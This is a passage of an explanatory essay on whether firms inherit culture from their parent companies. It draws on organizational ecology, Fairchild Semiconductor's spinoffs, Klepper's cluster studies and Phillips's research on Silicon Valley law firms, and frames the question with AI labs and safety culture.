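# Spinoff genealogies and inherited culture, from Fairchild Semiconductor to AI labs

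## What does it mean for a company to inherit a culture?

In research on organizations, a spinoff is a new firm whose founders left an existing firm in the same industry. The firm they left is the parent, and the new one is its offspring. Spinoffs often resemble their parents in what they make, whom they hire and how they organize work, and sociologists and economists have tried to establish how much of the resemblance comes from the parent. The best-known family descends from Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker whose former employees started Intel and many other firms in Silicon Valley.

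Three artificial intelligence companies can be studied in the same way. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. A group of former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. To judge whether a way of handling danger passed along this line, we first need to know what it would mean for one company to pass it to another.

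The business press also uses "spinoff" for a divestiture, in which a company makes one of its divisions a separate firm. Furlan and Grandinetti (2018), in *Can routines be inherited?*, distinguish divestitures from other spinoffs and group them with a company's internal growth. A divested division usually keeps its staff, equipment and manuals, so it would be unsurprising if it kept working as before. The founders of a spinoff in the sense used here leave with what they remember and whoever agrees to join them, sometimes against the parent company's wishes.

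### Why the founding matters

Organizational ecology studies how populations of organizations arise, change and die out. The sociologists Hannan and Freeman proposed it in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) as an alternative to the dominant view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. Ecologists mostly follow every brewery, newspaper or labour union in a region over many years and estimate how the rates of founding and failure change with, for example, the number of such organizations that already exist. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) recounts Hannan and Freeman's finding that foundings of American unions first rose with the number of unions and later fell. The theory attributes the rise to growing legitimacy and the fall to competition.

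*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) gives the classical form of the ecologists' claim about inertia: an existing organization faces strong pressure to stay as it is, so a population of organizations changes mainly through births and deaths. The pressures include money sunk in equipment and specialized staff, vested interests, and a history that people cite to justify what they already do. If the claim is right, the choices founders make in the first months matter for a long time, and so does the place where the founders learned to make them.

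One such choice is the blueprint, the founders' model of how a firm should hire, motivate and control its people. A founder might look for recruits who will fit in and trust colleagues to keep each other in line, or hire for a specific skill and rely on managers to check the work. AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, a summary of a 1999 article by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, describes their argument as strong path dependence, in which a firm's early conditions shape it later. Haveman and David report a related study of young high-technology firms in California, in which firms that changed their blueprint failed more often afterwards and grew more slowly in market value. Bringing in a chief executive from outside also slowed growth but did not affect the failure rate. Such results need careful interpretation because poor performance can drive both change and failure. Haveman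 and David add that badly performing organizations may benefit from change.

Imprinting is the lasting mark that conditions at founding leave on a firm. The term comes from biology, where it describes how a newly hatched gosling follows the first moving thing it sees. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea to the study of organizations in a 1965 essay. According to *Imprinting*, an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, he argued that organizations take on features typical of their social surroundings at the time of founding. Firms from the same period and region are in fact disproportionately similar. This complicates claims that one company inherited its culture from another, because Stinchcombe's argument implies that two chip makers that started in the same valley in the same year should look alike even if nobody ever moved between them.

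He also gave a reason for founders to rely on what they know. He thought new organizations fail more often than old ones partly because their members have to learn new roles and how to work together. Founders who bring a familiar division of labour, or familiar colleagues, presumably have less to learn.

### Routines and the comparison with genes

A routine is a repeated way of working that members of a firm know how to carry out together, such as how a hospital ward hands over patients between shifts. In a 1982 book, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines with genes. Furlan and Grandinetti explain that routines resemble genes because they store the instructions that guide a firm's behaviour and because people can replicate them. Nelson and Winter were thinking of a firm that opens a second plant modelled on its first. Later researchers extended the idea to spinoffs,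 with founders carrying routines from the parent firm to the new one.

The comparison between routines and genes is loose. A cell copies a gene from a template that is physically present, and a company opening a second plant has something similar, since its people can go and look at the first. Founders of a spinoff have usually lost that access and have only their memories. Each participant in a routine typically knows one part of it and can't put all of that part into words. Routines can also change during the life of a single organization, and many social scientists have described economic evolution as Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, accept that routines adapt in this way but reject the label. A company can also pick up a routine from a firm it does not descend from, by imitating it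 or, as Nelson and Winter noted, by hiring away the people who run it.

Furlan and Grandinetti ask when a routine could still pass from a parent company to its spinoff. They separate the pattern that participants have in mind from the actions they perform on a given day. Founders cannot take the actions with them, because those are tied to a time and place, but they can remember the shared understanding of the pattern. It becomes a routine again only when new colleagues come to share it. If that understanding is enough to rebuild the working habits, any one participant can transfer the routine. If the habits have come to include more than that understanding covers, the whole team has to leave together. In their example, assemblers reorder their steps without thinking when a wooden part replaces the usual plastic one, and would probably not mention this if asked to describe the job. The argument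 is theoretical and uses no new data. They also assume that the parent and spinoff face the same environment, and they do not explain how the spinoff's recruits learn the routine. Even so, investigators can apply the argument by checking who left the parent and with whom.

### What founders can carry

Besides routines, founders can take resources with them: money, a reputation, or clients who follow a departing partner, as in the Silicon Valley law firms that the sociologist Damon Phillips studied. They can also carry beliefs about what the technology will do, how much risk is acceptable and who should have a say.

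An outsider can check resources and routines, at least roughly. Clients and money leave records, and anybody who watches people work for long enough can see their routines. Asking people about their routines is a poor substitute for watching them. Furlan and Grandinetti cite research in which reference librarians thought their work was highly varied compared with that of travel agents, but observation showed that the librarians' work varied much less.

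An observer has to infer a company's beliefs from its conduct, and the same conduct can fit several beliefs. A company may delay a product because its managers fear an accident, because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, or because the product does not work yet. The company's own statements help only a little, because it has commercial reasons to say it is careful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls overstating one's commitment to safety "safetywashing." The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, recommended looking for places where an organization's practices conflict with its stated values, and then finding out what drives the practices. Beliefs should be easiest to detect where acting on them requires giving something up.

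### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The panel expanded on it in 1988 but gave little guidance on how to assess it. A third report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. IAEA (1998) still found that nobody had adequately summarized the principle's practical applications. Other industries have their own versions. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, lists several definitions, including "the way we do things around here",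 and acknowledges that none is universal.

A narrower definition of safety culture is more useful for comparing companies. It is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards when safety conflicts with other goals, since almost any company favours safety when it does not conflict with them. The nuclear panel expected readers to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions about things an inspector can check.

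Several of those questions concern the power to stop work. Is there a senior manager whose main responsibility is safety, and how does that person's standing compare with that of other department heads? When safety concerns delay a plant's start-up, do managers use the delay to show staff that safety comes first? For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of starting up a plant is launching a model. Good evidence would be a launch that somebody with authority held back even though doing so seriously hurt the company.

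The IAEA also asks whether staff have a way to report errors that they corrected at once or that had no detectable effect, and whether they use it. The panel advises managers to discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages people to conceal mistakes. Reporting matters at AI developers because employees may come across new risks that senior managers would not otherwise see, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

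Culture also shows in how a company treats people who object. Can junior staff take a concern directly to the plant manager? Does the company reward and publicly recognize people who raise concerns? Can anyone name a promotion that went ahead, or fell through, because of the candidate's attitude to safety? The last question is especially useful because answering it requires a specific case, which a company cannot easily make up.

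Outsiders can answer few of these questions from written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for a "strong speak-up culture", but the evidence it quotes comes from the company's own policy: a channel for anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, and a promise not to use non-disparagement terms (which forbid criticism of an employer) to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can cite these promises, but an outsider would still want to know whether anyone had used the channel and how that person fared afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise asks auditors to check not only that policies exist but also whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents.

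Safety culture is also hard to trace from firm to firm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions against treating it as a component that an organization can install, because whether a warning changes anything depends on authority, incentives and how decisions are made. A cautious habit that a founder carries faithfully into a new company might no longer stop anything if the investors and chain of command are different.

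### Five explanations for likeness and difference

There are five possible explanations for why two companies treat hazards in the same way, or in pointedly different ways. Each has an everyday example in restaurants.

- Inheritance: founders carried over something they had learned at the parent. A cook whose first employer made her taste every sauce before it left the kitchen opens her own restaurant and makes her cooks do the same.
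- Sorting: people who already shared a belief left, or joined, together. Three vegetarians who took jobs at a steakhouse for the money quit and open a café that serves no meat.
- Reaction: founders deliberately do the opposite of what the parent did. A chef who endured years of shouting forbids it in his own kitchen.
- Common source: both firms drew on the same outside community or discipline. Two restaurants keep identical temperature logs because both owners went to the same catering college.
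- Copying: one existing firm adopts another's published or observed practice. A café introduces a loyalty card, and a month later the café across the road has one too.

Several of these can operate at once, and we can tell them apart mainly by dates and biographies. If the cook already tasted every sauce before she took her first job, the restaurant did not teach her to. If a parent company took up a practice only after the founders had left, the founders cannot have learned it there, and copying or a common source becomes more likely. Sorting and reaction are harder to tell apart, since both can make a spinoff unlike its parent. To separate them, we need to know whether the founders held their conviction before they joined the parent company or formed it because of what they saw there.

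People often use "inherited" without making these distinctions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI developers with weak safety practices may have "inherited" norms from academia, with its pressure to publish, or from startups, with their emphasis on speed. In the terms above, this is a common source, because the norms came from whole communities rather than a particular parent.

### Three tests for inheritance

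A likeness between parent and spinoff should exceed what is usual in the industry before it counts as evidence of inheritance. The right comparison is with firms of similar age and location whose founders did not come from the parent, since Stinchcombe's argument predicts a good deal of resemblance among those anyway. If every large AI developer publishes a safety policy, finding one at two related developers is no evidence of descent. An unusual detail that only those two share would be stronger evidence.

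Second, someone should be able to show a channel, meaning people who learned the practice by taking part in it at the parent and then set it up at the offspring. A complicated routine may need most of a team to carry it over. Research on spinoffs has often left this step out. Furlan and Grandinetti point out that it has tended to infer inheritance from the superior performance of spinoffs, especially those with successful parents, which is indirect evidence at best.

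The trait should also persist after the company hires people who never worked at the parent, and through some occasion when dropping it would have been profitable. There is no agreed period after which a trait counts as lasting. Persistence can also mislead, because a regulator or a large customer may be keeping the practice in place. If a practice disappears within a year or two of the founding, the founders may well have brought it with them, but it did not leave an imprint.

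## What did Fairchild's offspring take with them?

Fairchild Semiconductor was itself a spinoff of a laboratory that William Shockley opened in Mountain View, California, in the mid-1950s with money from the industrialist Arnold Beckman. Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories, hired about a dozen young scientists and engineers and trained them to work with silicon. Silicon is a semiconductor, which means that engineers can adjust how well it carries current by adding traces of other elements. A transistor uses this property to switch or amplify an electrical signal.

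Shockley was a poor manager. Wolfe (1983), in *The Tinkerings of Robert Noyce*, a magazine profile of one of the engineers, describes how Shockley posted everyone's salary on a bulletin board and made employees rate each other. Convinced that someone was sabotaging the work, he put one of them through a lie-detector test. He also wanted to develop a four-layer diode, while several of his best people preferred transistors. According to Laws (2017), in *Fairchild Semiconductor*, eight employees asked Beckman to appoint a new manager, and when that failed they looked for a way to leave. On 19 September 1957 they signed papers to start a company with $1.38 million from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast manufacturer. Fairchild Camera had an option to buy the new firm for $3 million. It exercised the option in 1959, and each founder received $250,000 in stock.

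Employees began leaving Fairchild almost at once. Rheem Semiconductor, which the Computer History Museum counts as the first Fairchild spinoff, started in 1959. In 1961 four of the eight founders (Jean Hoerni, Eugene Kleiner, Jay Last and Sheldon Roberts) set up Amelco to make circuits for the military contractor Teledyne. Signetics also started that year, and General Microelectronics followed in 1963. Charles Sporck, who had run Fairchild's manufacturing, left in 1967 to rebuild National Semiconductor. Two more founders, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, started Intel in 1968, and a group of eight under the marketing manager Jerry Sanders started Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in 1969.

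### Why they left

Money was part of the reason. The founders' windfall was common knowledge, and Laws writes that later employees had received only modest stock grants, if any. An engineer with a good idea could see that the people who had got rich were the ones who had started a company.

The other complaint was about the owner. According to Wolfe, Noyce believed the head office was diverting too much of the chip division's profit into ventures in other fields. Laws says the division lacked the money to build new production plants and the equity to keep key employees, and that by the late 1960s it had serious trouble introducing new products and meeting demand. In October 1967 it lost money for the first time since its start-up phase. Moore later blamed the decline partly on control by "an East Coast company", but added that he and his colleagues had made a tremendous number of mistakes.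 After he and Noyce left, the owner hired a team of Motorola executives to replace them.

Fairchild's founders had also left Shockley's company because of their boss and a technical disagreement, so they had already seen that leaving could work. The economist Steven Klepper noticed a close parallel between Fairchild and Olds Motor Works in early Detroit. At both companies, outsiders who knew little about the industry controlled the money, and employees left to pursue ideas the company had turned down. He and a colleague later based a model of spinoffs on such disagreements.

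### How many offspring were there?

Counts of the companies descended from Fairchild vary widely by source. In 1968 the journalist Don Hoefler traced 15 local chip companies to Fairchild in an article. The trade association SEMI extended his research into a genealogy chart. On the chart's 1986 printing, the museum counts 126 semiconductor companies that trace directly to Fairchild. Laws, who worked at both Fairchild and AMD, gives 125, and Wolfe gives "more than fifty".

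Klepper got a much smaller number by using a stricter rule. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper 2009, published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2010), he assigned each spinoff one main parent, the semiconductor firm where its primary founder last worked. He combined a SEMI genealogy covering 1955 to 1986 with a consulting company's annual lists of the larger chip producers. By this count, Fairchild had 24 of the 91 spinoffs, followed by National with nine and Intel with six.

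Genealogy charts usually draw a line between two companies if just one founder of the newer company worked at the older one. Many firms had several founders who came from different employers. General Microelectronics had three founders from Fairchild and one from the US Marine Corps. VLSI Technology, founded in 1979, had one founder who had worked at both Fairchild and Synertek, two from Synertek, and one from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Knowing that such a company descended from Fairchild reveals little about whose habits it adopted.

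National is especially hard to classify. Eight engineers from Sperry Rand founded it in Connecticut in 1959, and it had been making semiconductors for years when new investors hired Sporck and several of his colleagues to re-establish it in California. Klepper follows the usual practice of counting it as a Fairchild spinoff, but asks whether it should be one. Under the definition used here, the 1967 National is a spinoff only if we treat the restart as a founding.

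Later family trees include companies with even looser ties to Fairchild. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchildren* includes Applied Materials, whose founder came from Union Carbide and Apogee Chemicals but took money from Noyce. It also includes Oracle, whose founders mostly came from the recording company Ampex. Oracle is connected to Fairchild because it took investment from a venture capital firm started by a Fairchild alumnus and because it acquired Sun Microsystems in 2009, more than thirty years after Oracle was founded.

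Failed companies also tend to drop out of the record. The museum acknowledges that more of the companies failed than succeeded, but the best-known count of Fairchild's legacy includes only those that survived long enough to go public. Endeavor's *How Silicon Valley Became "Silicon Valley"* is the source of the claim that 92 public companies, worth about $2.1 trillion in 2014, trace back to Fairchild. Endeavor also wrote the report to encourage local entrepreneurs, and one of its lessons is that a few successful founders can spawn many companies.

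The family tree could just as well start a generation earlier, with Shockley. Wolfe observes that practically every important branch of the industry leads back to Shockley's building, where all eight Fairchild founders had worked. Yet nobody credits Shockley's lie detector and peer ratings with shaping Silicon Valley's culture. Descent from Shockley's company was as direct as descent from Fairchild, so descent alone can't establish that later companies inherited a way of running a company.

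### People and the planar process

The movement of people, at least, is well documented. Intel recruited many scientists and managers from Fairchild, including Andrew Grove, who later became Intel's chief executive. Sporck took Floyd Kvamme, Pierre Lamond and Don Valentine to National, and all eight of AMD's founders came from Fairchild. *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors* uses patent records to track inventors between employers. It attributes much of the high mobility in Silicon Valley to spinoffs, and most of the additional movement was from established firms to recent entrants. These moves therefore sometimes met, or nearly met, Furlan and Grandinetti's condition for passing on a complicated routine, which is that most of the team leaves together.

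The people who left Fairchild knew the planar process, which Hoerni invented there in 1959. A transistor works at the boundaries between regions of silicon that contain different impurities, and contamination at those boundaries can ruin it. Hoerni covered the silicon with a layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass. Workers open small windows in the glass, let the impurities diffuse through them into the silicon, and leave glass over the boundaries to protect them. The finished surface is nearly flat, hence the name. Noyce then realized that aluminium laid on top of the glass could connect several transistors on one piece of silicon, which made a practical integrated circuit possible. Chip making changed from handwork into something closer to printing. The historian Christophe Lécuyer, whom Laws quotes, considers the planar process the most important innovation in the industry's history.

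All the major manufacturers licensed the planar process, so making planar chips is not in itself evidence that a company descended from Fairchild. A licence gave a company the legal right to use the process and probably some documentation. Founders from Fairchild could add practical experience of which steps go wrong, how to tell, and what to do about it. If such experience mattered, Fairchild's descendants should have been quicker to use the process than other newcomers.

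Klepper's data allow a rough test. An annual buyers' guide listed 623 firms that started making integrated circuits in the United States between 1965 and 1987 and recorded which types each firm made. Fairchild led in monolithic circuits, which have all their components on a single piece of silicon and eventually took over most of the market. Hybrid circuits combine silicon parts with conventional components. In Silicon Valley, where nearly every entrant had some connection to Fairchild, 92% of new firms made monolithic circuits from the start, compared with 47% elsewhere. The gap remained large and statistically significant after Klepper accounted for the year of entry and what each firm had made before.

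Of the 294 firms that did not make monolithic circuits at entry, only 13% ever did so later, and those in Silicon Valley were not significantly more likely to switch than those elsewhere. If knowledge simply spread between neighbouring firms, the Silicon Valley firms should have switched more often. The result fits better with founders bringing the knowledge with them.

Still, the comparison is between regions, not families of firms. Klepper could not test directly whether offspring copied their parents' choice, because nearly all the spinoffs he could identify made monolithic circuits, as did their parents. He cites a companion paper, with Jon Kowalski and Francisco Veloso, that used finer product categories and found that spinoffs were significantly more likely to make the types of circuit their parents made. *Spinoffs and the ascension of Silicon Valley* (Cheyre, Kowalski and Veloso, 2015)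 studies integrated circuit makers of the same period and examines both the founders' backgrounds and the effects of being in a cluster. Technology is a sensible focus for this research because what a company makes is much easier to observe than how its managers behave.

### Did good parents have good offspring?

Klepper's main question was why chip making gathered in Silicon Valley and car making in Detroit. He proposed that the reason was mostly descent, with good firms producing good spinoffs that stayed nearby. Another common answer is that clusters help the companies in them, because skilled workers and suppliers are close by and useful news spreads.

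His model has two kinds of firm, high competence (H) and low competence (L). A potential entrant of type k expects a profit of Π_k + ε, where ε is a random amount spread evenly between −½ and ½. It enters if the total is not negative, which happens with probability Π_k + ½. A spinoff can be high-competence only if its parent was, and even then only with probability p. The chance of entry for a potential spinoff of an H parent is therefore

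p(Π_H + ½) + (1 − p)(Π_L + ½).

This exceeds the figure for an L parent by p(Π_H − Π_L). Better parents should have more offspring, and those offspring should be bigger and last longer on average. Location makes no difference in the model, except that founders stay where they already live and work.

The cluster theory amounts to adding a bonus M to every local firm's profit. The two explanations then predict different results for local companies not descended from a leading firm. If the place itself helps, those companies should do well too.

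Klepper traced 714 car makers that entered the industry by 1925. In any given year, companies in the Detroit area were 32% less likely to leave the industry than companies elsewhere. But only the Detroit spinoffs had this advantage, and other Detroit companies did no better than companies elsewhere. Among spinoffs of leading car makers, the nine that started with the most capital had an 87% lower annual risk of exit, although nine firms is a small group.

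The chip industry showed a similar pattern. Before Klepper accounted for firms' parentage, Silicon Valley firms had a 28% lower annual risk of leaving the business than firms outside the main electronics centres. The 29 spinoffs whose parent was one of the 20 largest producers had an 84% lower risk than other entrants, and once he accounted for them, Silicon Valley's advantage almost disappeared. These spinoffs were also much more likely to reach the top 20 themselves.

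The 84% figure is probably too high. Klepper could trace parentage thoroughly only for companies on the consultants' lists, which required a certain level of sales, and large firms tend to survive longer anyway. An Intel spinoff that collapsed after a year with almost no sales would not have counted among the offspring of top firms. Klepper recognizes the problem and replies that it should affect all regions equally, so the comparison between Silicon Valley and other places still holds. That is a reasonable defence of his claim about clusters, but it is less useful for judging how much a good parent helps.

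Talented engineers probably tried to work for the best companies, and they might have founded successful firms whatever they learned there. The study can't separate this sorting from inheritance because it has no data on what the founders knew before joining the parent. *Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) finds that across patenting firms more generally, spinoffs outperform other entrants and their performance is strongly linked to the parent's technological strength. The pattern therefore seems robust, but sorting or inheritance could explain it here too.

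Some of Klepper's results don't fit his model. After he allowed for market share, age and acquisitions, Silicon Valley firms still produced spinoffs at about five times the rate of firms elsewhere, or a little over twice the rate with Fairchild left out. Texas Instruments co-invented the integrated circuit and consistently had a larger market share than Fairchild, yet only three of its spinoffs appear on the lists of larger producers, compared with 14 of Fairchild's. Klepper suggests that the turmoil at Fairchild may explain the difference, and he also mentions California's refusal to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors.

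*Scaling Production*, a paper for the Business History Conference, re-examines his account of Detroit and points out that the account relies mainly on how long firms survived. Survival is only a rough measure of a company's success, and it is even less reliable as a measure of what the company inherited.

Offspring also have to differ from their parents to outperform them. Fairchild's market share never exceeded 13%. In 1980 it was 7%, while Signetics, National, Intel and AMD together had 32%. Klepper concludes that the spinoffs must have done some things differently, but admits that a theory in which they inherit their parents' traits does not explain what those things were.

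### Did Noyce's style spread?

Wolfe makes the best-known claim about culture: "Everywhere the Fairchild émigrés went, they took the Noyce approach with them." He describes Noyce's Fairchild as a company with no reserved parking spaces, no executive suites and almost no dress code. In his account, engineers just out of graduate school ran major projects, and any of them could make a purchase of any size unless somebody objected strongly enough to stop it.

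Wolfe gives little evidence for that sentence. He follows it with an invented executive from the East who phones a Californian company and is startled when the secretary calls him by his first name. The only offspring he describes in detail is Intel, which Noyce ran himself. That Noyce managed two companies in a similar way is not evidence that other people learned his style and took it elsewhere. To show that, we would need a close look at a firm like Signetics or AMD, where Noyce did not work.

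The article was also meant to be flattering. According to Intel's *Introducing Robert Noyce and Silicon Valley*, Esquire commissioned it for an anniversary issue about 50 Americans who had a positive effect on the country. Leslie Berlin's 2005 biography, *The Man Behind the Microchip*, portrays Noyce less heroically, as a manager who disliked confrontation and tended to avoid hard decisions. Some of what looked like trust in young engineers may have been reluctance to overrule anyone.

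Even in Wolfe's telling, Intel was less egalitarian than its parking lot suggested, and the equality he describes was mainly among engineers. Grove inspected offices for tidiness, and the company regularly graded employees on a five-step scale. It also recorded how many people arrived after 8:10 a.m., and if 7% or more of a section were late for three months, the whole section had to sign in. Noyce saw unions as a threat to the company's survival. Production depended on rows of women at worktables, but the stock options Wolfe mentions went to the engineers and most of the office staff.

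The style also has several possible origins. Wolfe traces it to Noyce's childhood in Grinnell, Iowa, among Congregationalists who rejected hierarchy in church and in society. The museum says Fairchild's openness derived from "management by walking around" at Hewlett-Packard, an older electronics company nearby. Lécuyer's *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), a history of the area's industry from 1930, shows that electronics firms there had worked out ways to attract and motivate skilled employees before Fairchild existed. If informality was also common among local electronics firms by then, finding it at a Fairchild spinoff is weak evidence of inheritance, because a common source would explain it equally well.

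### Intel, AMD and National

These three companies turned out quite different, even though they started within about two years of each other, a few miles apart, with leaders from Fairchild. If Fairchild had a single culture that its people carried with them, it should be easiest to see here. One likely reason for the differences is that the leaders came from different parts of Fairchild.

Noyce had been Fairchild's general manager and Moore its director of research, and at Intel they bet on a new product to replace the magnetic cores that computers then used for memory. Intel spent its first year almost entirely on research and sold less than $3,000 worth of goods, but by 1972 its sales had reached $23.4 million. Sanders, who came from marketing, planned from the beginning for AMD to sell improved versions of popular circuits that Fairchild and Texas Instruments had developed. At National,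 Sporck's team came from manufacturing and marketing and built a broad business in standard parts. Sporck became known in the industry for running the company as cheaply as he could, and Sanders for spending freely.

The record on hierarchy is lopsided because writers have paid far more attention to Intel than to Fairchild's other offspring. At Intel, Noyce gave up even the cubicles he had tolerated at Fairchild and put everyone in one large room with low partitions. When a decision affected two departments, a council of people from both settled it without going up a chain of command. Wherever these ideas came from, Noyce took them further at Intel than at Fairchild, where he answered to an owner in New York.

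Stock ownership looks more like a reaction to Fairchild's practice than a continuation of it. The Computer History Museum credits Fairchild with granting stock options early, but Laws, one of the museum's own contributors, describes a company that gave later employees little or nothing. The two accounts are compatible if the early grants were few. Intel offered all its engineers options from the start. Noyce had concluded at Fairchild that options were a better incentive than profit sharing, because people who share profits prefer to work on products that already sell.

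Research is the clearest case of reaction, because Moore, who helped make the decision, explained it. He had directed Fairchild's separate research laboratory in Palo Alto. In a 1996 essay, *Some Personal Perspectives on Research in the Semiconductor Industry*, he recalled that it had become harder and harder to transfer new products and processes from the laboratory to the factory. Intel therefore had no separate laboratory, and its engineers developed new processes in the production facility. Moore accepted that this made manufacturing somewhat less efficient. His objection to a separate laboratory came from running one at Fairchild, not from a view he already held when he arrived, so this is reaction rather than sorting.

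The technology that Intel developed in this way came largely from Fairchild. Researchers there had done pioneering work on the metal oxide semiconductor (MOS) process and built the first commercial silicon-gate devices, in which silicon replaces the metal in the part of the transistor that controls the current. Fairchild never turned its early work on MOS memory into a strong market position. Intel's founders hired many of Fairchild's scientists and used the silicon-gate process for their memory chips, but did not set up a separate research laboratory.

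## What have studies measured about spinoff inheritance?

Fairchild was only one parent, so we can't tell from its history what its spinoffs would have been like with a different one. To measure inheritance, researchers need many parents that differ from one another, a record of who left each of them, and similar firms whose founders came from somewhere else. Silicon Valley's law firms offer all of this, because a national directory lists their lawyers by name and rank every year. Damon Phillips used the directory to study which firms survived and, in a second study, which firms made a woman a partner.

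### Which law firms survived?

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed every law partnership in ten Silicon Valley cities from 1946 to 1996, as their number grew from six to 209. Of the 513 partnerships that existed at some point, 333 failed, meaning they disappeared from the directory or shrank to a single lawyer. Phillips counted a firm as offspring if at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley law firm in the previous three years, and 137 firms qualified. This rule is as loose as the one used to draw Fairchild family trees, so he also recorded what share of each founding team came from such firms.

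The other firms had no parent in the area. Some were branches of firms in San Francisco or elsewhere. Some of the rest must have had founders who had practised law in other cities, but he considered this too laborious to check. The study therefore compares firms with and without a local parent.

The founders' former rank matters in both studies. Associates are salaried lawyers, usually hired straight from law school, who work under the partners. Partners own the firm and share its profits. The most powerful are normally the name partners, who give the firm its name and handle its most important clients.

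Phillips's results are effects on a hazard rate, which is how often something happens among those to whom it could still happen. If 100 firms are open in January and eight close during the year, the yearly failure rate is about 0.08, which is also the average in his data. His model has the form

rate = exp(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where a depends on the firm's age, each x describes the firm or its circumstances, and each b is a coefficient that he estimates from the data. Raising x by one multiplies the rate by e^b. A coefficient of zero makes no difference, 0.69 doubles the rate and −0.69 halves it.

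A firm that had just lost someone to a new venture was about four times as likely to fail as it would otherwise have been (the coefficient was 1.41, and e^1.41 is about 4.1). The coefficient fell by 0.10 each year, so the multiplier was about 2.5 after five years, 1.5 after ten, and one after about fourteen. Phillips allowed for ordinary departures at each rank, so this increase in risk was beyond the effect of losing a lawyer. The increase was larger if the new firm competed directly with the old one. The parent's failure rate was about 1.5 times as high when the offspring worked in no more than a quarter of the parent's areas of law, and about seven times as high when they shared more than half.

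The damage to the parent firm suggests that the spinoff's founders took something valuable, but that may have been only clients. How spinoffs fared is better evidence of what they inherited.

| Offspring compared | Coefficient | Failure rate multiplied by | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All founders from local firms, against none | −0.33 | 0.72 | significant |
| Offspring in their first six years, against firms with no local parent | −0.48 | 0.62 | significant |
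| Founded by a former name partner, against a former associate | −0.82 | 0.44 | significant |
| Founded by a former regular partner, against a former associate | −0.62 | 0.54 | marginal |
| Parent had recently failed, against other parents | 0.85 | 2.3 | significant |
| Several parents, against one | 0.89 | 2.4 | marginal |

Having a parent firm helped a new law firm, and having a high-ranking founder helped it more. Founders bringing clients with them could explain both results, since name partners have the best clients. The advantage over firms without a local parent was also temporary, and Phillips found no significant difference after six years.

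Comparing firms with one parent to firms with several is a better test of whether founders bring routines as well as clients. If founders mainly bring clients and contacts, a firm whose founders come from two parents should have more of both and do better. If they bring habits of work, they have to reconcile two sets of habits and may quarrel over them. Firms with several parents failed about 2.4 times as often, which favours the second explanation. However, there were only 19 of these firms, and their founding teams were larger, averaging 4.6 lawyers against 2.9 for firms with one parent. Phillips adjusted for firm size, but a large group of founders may find more to argue about wherever they came from.

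The offspring of failed parents suggest that inheritance can also be a disadvantage. Phillips's explanation is that the founders took with them whatever had ruined the parent, such as poor routines or a weak client base. He considered whether the break-up had damaged both firms, but then the offspring should have failed mostly while they were young, and they didn't. He couldn't tell, however, whether failing firms had employed less capable lawyers in the first place.

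Phillips also estimated that doubling the parent's size cut the new firm's failure rate by about a third when the founder had been an associate or regular partner, but raised it by nearly a fifth when the founder had been a name partner. He thinks this is because senior lawyers had absorbed, and often written, procedures that suited a large organization but burdened a small one. He concludes from this, and from his findings on failed parents, that founders may bring resources and routines with them whether or not these are useful.

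Founders might also have left because their firms were already failing, in which case the departures would be a result of the parent's trouble, not a cause. To check this, Phillips estimated each firm's risk of failure from its size, age, growth and other features, then tested whether firms at higher risk produced more founders. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant. The check depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and the directory contains no reliable information on profits or clients.

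### Promoting women to partner

The second study, *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005), examined whether firms promoted women to partner. Promotion reveals more about a firm's values than survival does, because it depends partly on partners' beliefs about who is fit to lead. More than half of the parent firms that had hired women as associates never made one a partner.

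He began the study period in 1963 because none of the firms in his sample had a woman associate before then. This left 421 firms, including 134 offspring. He followed each until the first year it had a woman partner. By 1996, only 18 of the offspring (13%) had reached that point, about the same share as among all 421 firms.

For each offspring, he calculated how much of the parent's life, up to the founder's departure, had included at least one woman partner. He did the same for women associates. The second measure makes sense only alongside the first. Two parents might each have had women partners for five years, while one has employed women associates for ten years and the other for thirty. The second firm has passed over women for much longer, and its lawyers have had more time to get used to women working only in junior jobs.

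Other things equal, an offspring firm's rate of promoting a woman to partner was about 2.4 times as high for each extra tenth of the parent firm's life with a woman partner, and roughly half as high for each extra tenth with women associates.

Phillips then compared the offspring with firms that had no local parent. On average they did not differ, with a coefficient of zero to two decimal places, but the results varied widely by kind of parent. Offspring of parents with the strongest history of women partners had a coefficient of +4.35, and those of parents with the longest history of women as associates had −4.46. If the parent had never employed women at either rank, its offspring were indistinguishable from firms without a parent. A woman therefore had a better chance at a firm whose founders came from an all-male office than at one whose founders had spent years in an office where women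 were always associates.

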